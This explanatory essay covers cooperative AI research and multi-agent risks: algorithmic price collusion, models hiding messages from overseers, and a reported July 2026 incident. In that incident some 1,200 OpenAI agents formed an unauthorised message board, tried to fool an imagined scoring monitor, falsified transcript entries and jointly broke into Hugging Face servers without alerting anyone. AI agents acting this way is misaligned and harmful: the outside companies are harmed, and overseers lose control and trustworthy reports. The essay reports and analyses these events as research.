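This is a small case of the main objection to the whole field, which Dafoe and colleagues raised themselves. Cooperation, by their definition, benefits those who take part, but it can harm everyone else. Suppose two bookshops each sell 50 copies of a book at 10 pounds, and each copy costs them 8. Together they make a profit of 200 pounds. If their pricing programs learn to keep the price at 15 and the shops still sell 80 copies between them, their profit rises to 560 pounds. The 80 buyers pay 400 pounds more in total and 20 people go without the book, so customers lose more than the 360 pounds the shops gain by cooperating. Economists have found signs that pricing programs could learn to do this without communicating.

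The four capabilities are also useful for coercion. A blackmailer needs to understand what the victim fears, communicate convincingly and commit to the threat. A dictator can use insights about institutions to secure obedience. Cooperation itself also often relies on coercion, as when a contract works because a court can punish whoever breaks it. Researchers therefore could not simply remove everything coercive from the field.

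A related objection is that cooperative AI research is ordinary capabilities research under another name. A program that understands people and negotiates well is a better product, so companies will build it anyway. Critch rated multi-agent reinforcement learning low in his 2020 ranking, and the results from Gathering support his caution, since agents with larger networks became more aggressive.

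In reply, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate tend to make the world better off overall. They gave three reasons. First, cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, and if nearly everybody gets better at it, few people are left out. Second, gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in the ability to cooperate add up. Third, larger cooperative groups have tended to outcompete smaller, more predatory ones, in evolution from single cells to animals and in human history from tribes to states.

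The argument about cancelling out is the most interesting and the most fragile. It works if both sides improve equally, but a few companies own the best AI systems, and their customers get them before other people do. Dafoe and colleagues also think nuclear weapons have made leaders more careful with each other. But deterrence has to work every time, and one failure could outweigh decades of success. The historical argument has a similar problem, since many large states grew by conquest and the agenda itself suggests that competition between groups drove the great advances in cooperation. CLR was more confident than this evidence allows when it described making powerful systems more cooperative as "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future".

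Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether researchers could favour abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. One such ability may be ordinary talk, because listeners can ignore a speaker who isn't useful to them. Tools that verify facts may be another, since they help honest parties more than liars. The most precise suggestion is that commitment devices that need everyone's consent, like contracts, may be safer than those one party can use alone.

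The threat game shows why this might work. A threatener who can bind itself alone gains 5 at the target's expense. If the commitment needed the target's signature, the target would refuse, since it gets −5 under the threat and 0 without it. But an agreement between the bookshops to keep prices high would pass the same test, because both would sign it. Requiring consent protects only the parties who must sign, so a test that catches collusion would also have to count the effect on customers and other outsiders, who may be numerous and hard to identify.

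Dafoe and colleagues also proposed test environments that measure how coercive an AI system is. Such a test would need to distinguish a system's ability to coerce from its tendency to do so, since a good negotiator may know how to threaten but never do it. The research is at an early stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work in the field, gave Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop practical measures of coercive abilities in 2025 and 2026. These abilities include some that also support cooperation, such as making commitments credible.

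### From an agenda to a foundation

The foundation began with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures), according to the EA Forum page *Cooperative AI Foundation*. An early grant provided $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer, who also worked on voting rules for preference training. Thore Graepel, who co-authored the Gathering study and the 2020 agenda, has since joined the foundation's board.

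The Cooperative AI Foundation also trains researchers. Its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications, 35 per cent more than the year before, for 14 places. One of the new fellows will study how agents coordinate covertly, and another will build decoy agents to catch other agents colluding. Forty-five people attended the foundation's summer school in Toronto in August 2026. These numbers are small compared with the staff of any large AI developer, but the field had no organisation of its own when Clifton began posting his agenda.

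In June 2026 the foundation announced its largest call for research so far, a fund of up to 10 million dollars with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. A single project can receive up to 1 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) names four priorities:

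- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces where agents from several organisations meet;
- the science of agent networks, including how abilities emerge in a group and how a network becomes unstable;
- the systems for identity, reputation and commitment that agents rely on when they deal with strangers;
- ways to monitor large populations of agents and limit the harm they do together.

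Commitment and reputation come straight from the 2020 agenda. The rest of the list focuses more on danger than that agenda did, and is closer to Manheim's catalogue of failures. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave a practical reason for the call: most agents still worked in teams under one principal, but agents from different owners were beginning to meet on shared networks, and making each model safe by itself would not be enough. The foundation expected companies to solve some of the resulting problems for commercial reasons and wanted to fund work on the others. That division is also its best answer to the charge of doing ordinary capabilities research, provided that it can tell in advance which problems companies will leave alone. For example, a shop has good reason to buy a program that bargains well, but much less reason to pay for a study of how prices change when every shop has one.

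## Groups of language-model agents in experiments and incidents, from 2023

The programs that competed for apples in DeepMind's experiments had each learned one small game. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and choose its own next step. Its owner can run thousands of copies at once and give each a task in plain English, and the copies can write to each other without anyone inventing a language for them. As companies began to release such agents from 2023, researchers could test the interaction problem on real products instead of extrapolating from simple games.

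*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, describes what might go wrong when advanced AI agents interact. Its 44 authors, who include Jesse Clifton, Joel Leibo and Jan Kulveit, thought researchers had neglected the subject partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare, and partly because a single agent already posed so many unsolved problems. Developers tested each system in isolation, although the systems would soon have to interact with one another.

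### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Two copies without this training failed to clear the road in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the two specialised copies failed in 31.

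Each specialised copy had learned a good rule, so an engineer who inspected either car, or tested it among drivers from its own country, would have found no fault. The researchers built the clash into the training, so the result cannot be used to estimate how often real cars would block an ambulance.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for cases where agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. One of their examples is a set of war games by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which language models controlled eight countries. All five models in the study escalated in some way, and arms races began even from neutral starting conditions with peaceful options open. However, the simulated wars had no real consequences for the models. People also write more about crises that escalated than about ones that ended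 quietly, so the models may have been continuing a kind of story that was common in their training data.

Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group would want to prevent. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing programs widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised stations' margins over the wholesale price by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all markets with any competition. For a station with a margin of 10 cents a litre, a 28 per cent rise adds 1.40 euros to the price of a 50-litre tank. Hammond and colleagues think the figures strongly suggest that these programs, which were far simpler than language models, had learned to collude.

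Hammond and colleagues expect more capable models to help with miscoordination, because agents that want the same thing mainly need to understand each other. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, where the agents' own goals conflict with the result people want, so agents that pursue those goals more skilfully may do more damage.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, each of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure. Clifton's work on bargaining had already discussed two of them, information asymmetries (when one agent knows something that another does not) and problems of commitment and trust.

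Network effects let a small change in one agent, or in who talks to whom, alter the behaviour of the whole group. For example, one agent's mistake may spread because the others repeat it. Selection pressures are the ways training and customers' choices favour bad habits, as when people keep buying the agent that bargains most ruthlessly. Destabilising dynamics include feedback loops like the one between the two bookshops in the opening section. In 2011 such a loop between two real pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to 24 million dollars.

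Multi-agent security covers attacks that spread from agent to agent or that several agents carry out together. An attacker may also combine models that each look safe. The spies who used Claude Code did something similar with a single model by splitting their operation into tasks that looked harmless.

The last factor is emergent agency, where a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. *The AI risk repository* (2024) now has a separate category for multi-agent risks, with the same three failures and seven factors.

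### General intelligence in a network

Tomašev and colleagues (2025) take the idea of emergent agency furthest in *Distributional AGI Safety*, arguing that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. A company can build an airliner that no employee could build alone, and a stock market combines information that no single trader has. Groups of agents might likewise gain abilities that their members lack, either by organizing like a company or by trading. Developers would have a commercial reason to build such groups, since a narrow specialist may be cheaper for many jobs than one system that can do everything.

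This possibility creates a problem for capability thresholds, which developers usually apply to one model at a time. Suppose a dangerous project needs skill in chemistry, purchasing and hacking, and a developer would restrict any model that had all three. Three models with one skill each would avoid the restriction and could work together. Critch and Krueger had already counted such a collection as one AI system in ARCHES. Tomašev and colleagues added a reason to expect such a collection to appear before a single model with all the skills, and proposed controlled markets in which people could audit the agents' dealings.

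The comparison with companies has a weakness. Every employee of an aircraft maker is generally intelligent, so somebody can notice if a plan stops making sense. A network of narrow agents might instead pass the faulty plan along.

Supervising such a network is also difficult. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes institutions for an economy of agents and describes a system that monitors each agent and each pair. According to the paper, the system does not analyse the whole network for groups that may be merging into something more capable. A network of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs, and checking every pair could still miss a plan divided among ten agents.

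### Lakes, prices and hidden messages

In the GovSim test, language models have to share a resource without exhausting it. In one version they fish from the same lake, and in others they graze animals on a common pasture or limit industrial pollution. Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tonnes a month, the remaining 50 double back to 100, and they can keep fishing indefinitely.

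If one fisher takes 20 tonnes in the first month and everyone takes 10 each month after that, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 to 80, 60 and then 20, and the lake is empty in the fourth month. The group could restore the stock by taking only 6 tonnes each in the second month, but all five would have to agree to do this at once, and four of them would be making up for the other's greed.

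Piatti and colleagues (2024) ran 15 language models through these games. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing in only about 54 per cent of cases, and that when one agent took too much, others often took more as well. Piatti and colleagues found that groups' success depended on being able to talk. Most models failed because they did not work out how their own catch would affect the group later.

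Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for competing firms. The models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, although their instructions did not tell them to collude. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high the prices went. A firm using such a model could therefore take part in something like a cartel without knowing it, and an investigator who searched for an agreement between the firms would find none.

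One response is to make agents communicate in ordinary language and have another system read their messages. Motwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could hide a secret in innocent-looking text so that the intended reader could recover it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-2 could not do it. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time and GPT-4 26 per cent, without being trained for it. Success rates rose when the sender and the reader shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The experiment measured a version of a scenario that Taylor and colleagues had only imagined in 2016, in which AI systems hide messages in cat pictures.

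### Do stronger models cooperate better?

Stronger models did better in GovSim, but general ability does not reliably predict how well agents cooperate. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of agents play a gift-giving game over several generations. Each gift was worth more to the receiver than to the giver. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. GPT-4o was generally more capable than Gemini 1.5 Flash, so something besides ability must have mattered, perhaps a difference in how the companies trained their models. In the hidden-message experiments, stronger models were also better at cooperating, but their overseers were trying to stop that cooperation.

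Models that behave well alone can also behave badly in a group, as the two driving models showed. However, the researchers had to construct that case, and all these experiments used models from before 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about systems in late 2026. A more capable model may manage the lake easily and be even better at hiding messages. An unplanned incident in July 2026 provided much richer evidence on newer models.

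### 1,200 agents on a message board

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw and return a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation.

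*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent’s actions and the reasoning it wrote before acting. Their statements about what agents believed or wanted rest largely on that reasoning.

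The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. Agents given these targets began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents on a server that they all used to install software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

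Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden texts without breaking in, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the research paper that described the test and concluded that a second program would inspect their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents spent the following days trying to deceive this program, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

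The agents organised the work quickly. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Agents announced a "hold" to ask others to leave something alone, and could veto a proposal. This sometimes worked well, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, though at least one recipient appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

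Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, agents tried to arrange for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little time left. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent urged it to "please honor commit" because the result would save hundreds.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for clues. On 10 July an agent found working login details exposed on the public internet. Early the next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's systems reveal private data, another agent reproduced the method, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 eventually took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

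The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop this. In May, an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a file it could not reach, and further notes turned into a message board. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using the server this way during a cyber test, but the person on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought the server down. OpenAI repaired it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July, one day before the new board appeared. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped how important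 the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

### What one agent could have done alone

Much of this would not have surprised a researcher who had studied only single agents. An agent that gets a high score in a way its designer did not intend is one of the five concrete problems of 2016, and impossible tasks give an agent more reason to cheat this way. OpenAI had even seen a lone agent try to break out of its isolated environment to reach the internet, on 8 May, after it could not open some files it needed for a spreadsheet.

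Having more agents also makes a break-in more likely, even if they can't communicate. Suppose each agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding its own way into an outside company's systems. The chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰, or about 99.8 per cent. On average, only six would get in, and each would have to work everything out for itself. If the agents share a message board, one agent's success can be enough to let all 1,200 in. In the real attack, one agent found the login details and hundreds used what those details led to.

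The experiments that sacrificed an agent's own task depended even more clearly on a group, because an agent that studies only its own situation gains nothing from information that arrives after it has stopped. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, though they warn that this is hard to establish without further experiments. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they had imagined, and some of their coordination may have distracted them more than it helped.

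The group also affected how agents treated limits that they had recognised. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One noted the problem and continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Occasionally the group restrained its members. During the large break-in, an agent that had gained access to somebody's email account asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first one obeyed.

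A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to tell. A developer could give every agent an easy way to report trouble. This is a remedy for single agents, but it might work especially well in a large group, because only one of the 1,200 agents would have had to use it.

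Under Hammond and colleagues' classification, this was mostly collusion. The agents cooperated with each other at the expense of OpenAI and Hugging Face, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. The groups in GovSim, by contrast, often depleted the lake they shared. One explanation is that a fish caught by one agent is lost to the others, whereas a general method of cheating would have helped every agent that had an impossible task. The incident supports the old objection to cooperative AI research, because within a few days the agents had built rough versions of the commitments and institutions that Dafoe and colleagues wanted to study and had used them against outsiders.

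The Hugging Face incident is weaker support for the patchwork idea. The agents specialised and achieved more together, but they were mostly copies of one powerful model rather than narrow specialists with complementary skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released. A developer would not have needed a much larger model to get a group like this.

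### What the investigators could not settle

The biggest open question is why the agents were willing to cooperate. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to work with other agents in some of their training. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model was also being trained while the earlier message board was available, so it might have learned there that looking for other agents is useful. Tracing this was not part of the investigators' task, and they could not put new questions to the model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Nobody has therefore reported the obvious experiment of running the same agents with and without a message board.

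The records were also hard to study. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, with computing credits worth roughly 400,000 dollars. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the attackers had been copies of the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

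The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from a direct copy of the board. The agents' motives are less certain because an AI classifier labelled them and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. The classifier judged that 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time wanted information about the scorer, and that 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to detect.

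Nobody knows how the project would have ended, either. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not find out why.

### Agents with different owners

Almost all the evidence from July concerns agents with the same developer, similar tasks and no competing customers. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. They often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense, perhaps because the sender and the reader were nearly identical. Hundreds of near-copies cooperated, a situation similar to Soares and Fallenstein's puzzle about a program and its copy. But the reasoning the investigators quote is about fairness and helping peers, so it does not show that the agents had solved that puzzle.

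Experiments that fill a whole group with copies of one model, as the war games and the gift-giving game did, have a similar limit. Simpler software provides good evidence about programs with different owners that meet in a real market. The programs at competing German petrol stations cooperated against customers, and another study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that programs also colluded on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands, where sellers compete for the most prominent offer on a page.

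Language-model agents from different developers may find this harder at first. Shared background knowledge made hidden messages more successful, and a Claude agent and a GPT agent would probably have less of it than two copies of either. But differences between agents can also be dangerous, since the two driving models failed precisely when they had learned different rules. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones that look for other agents. Neither they nor OpenAI tested what would happen if agents from two companies found the same board while working for customers who wanted different things.
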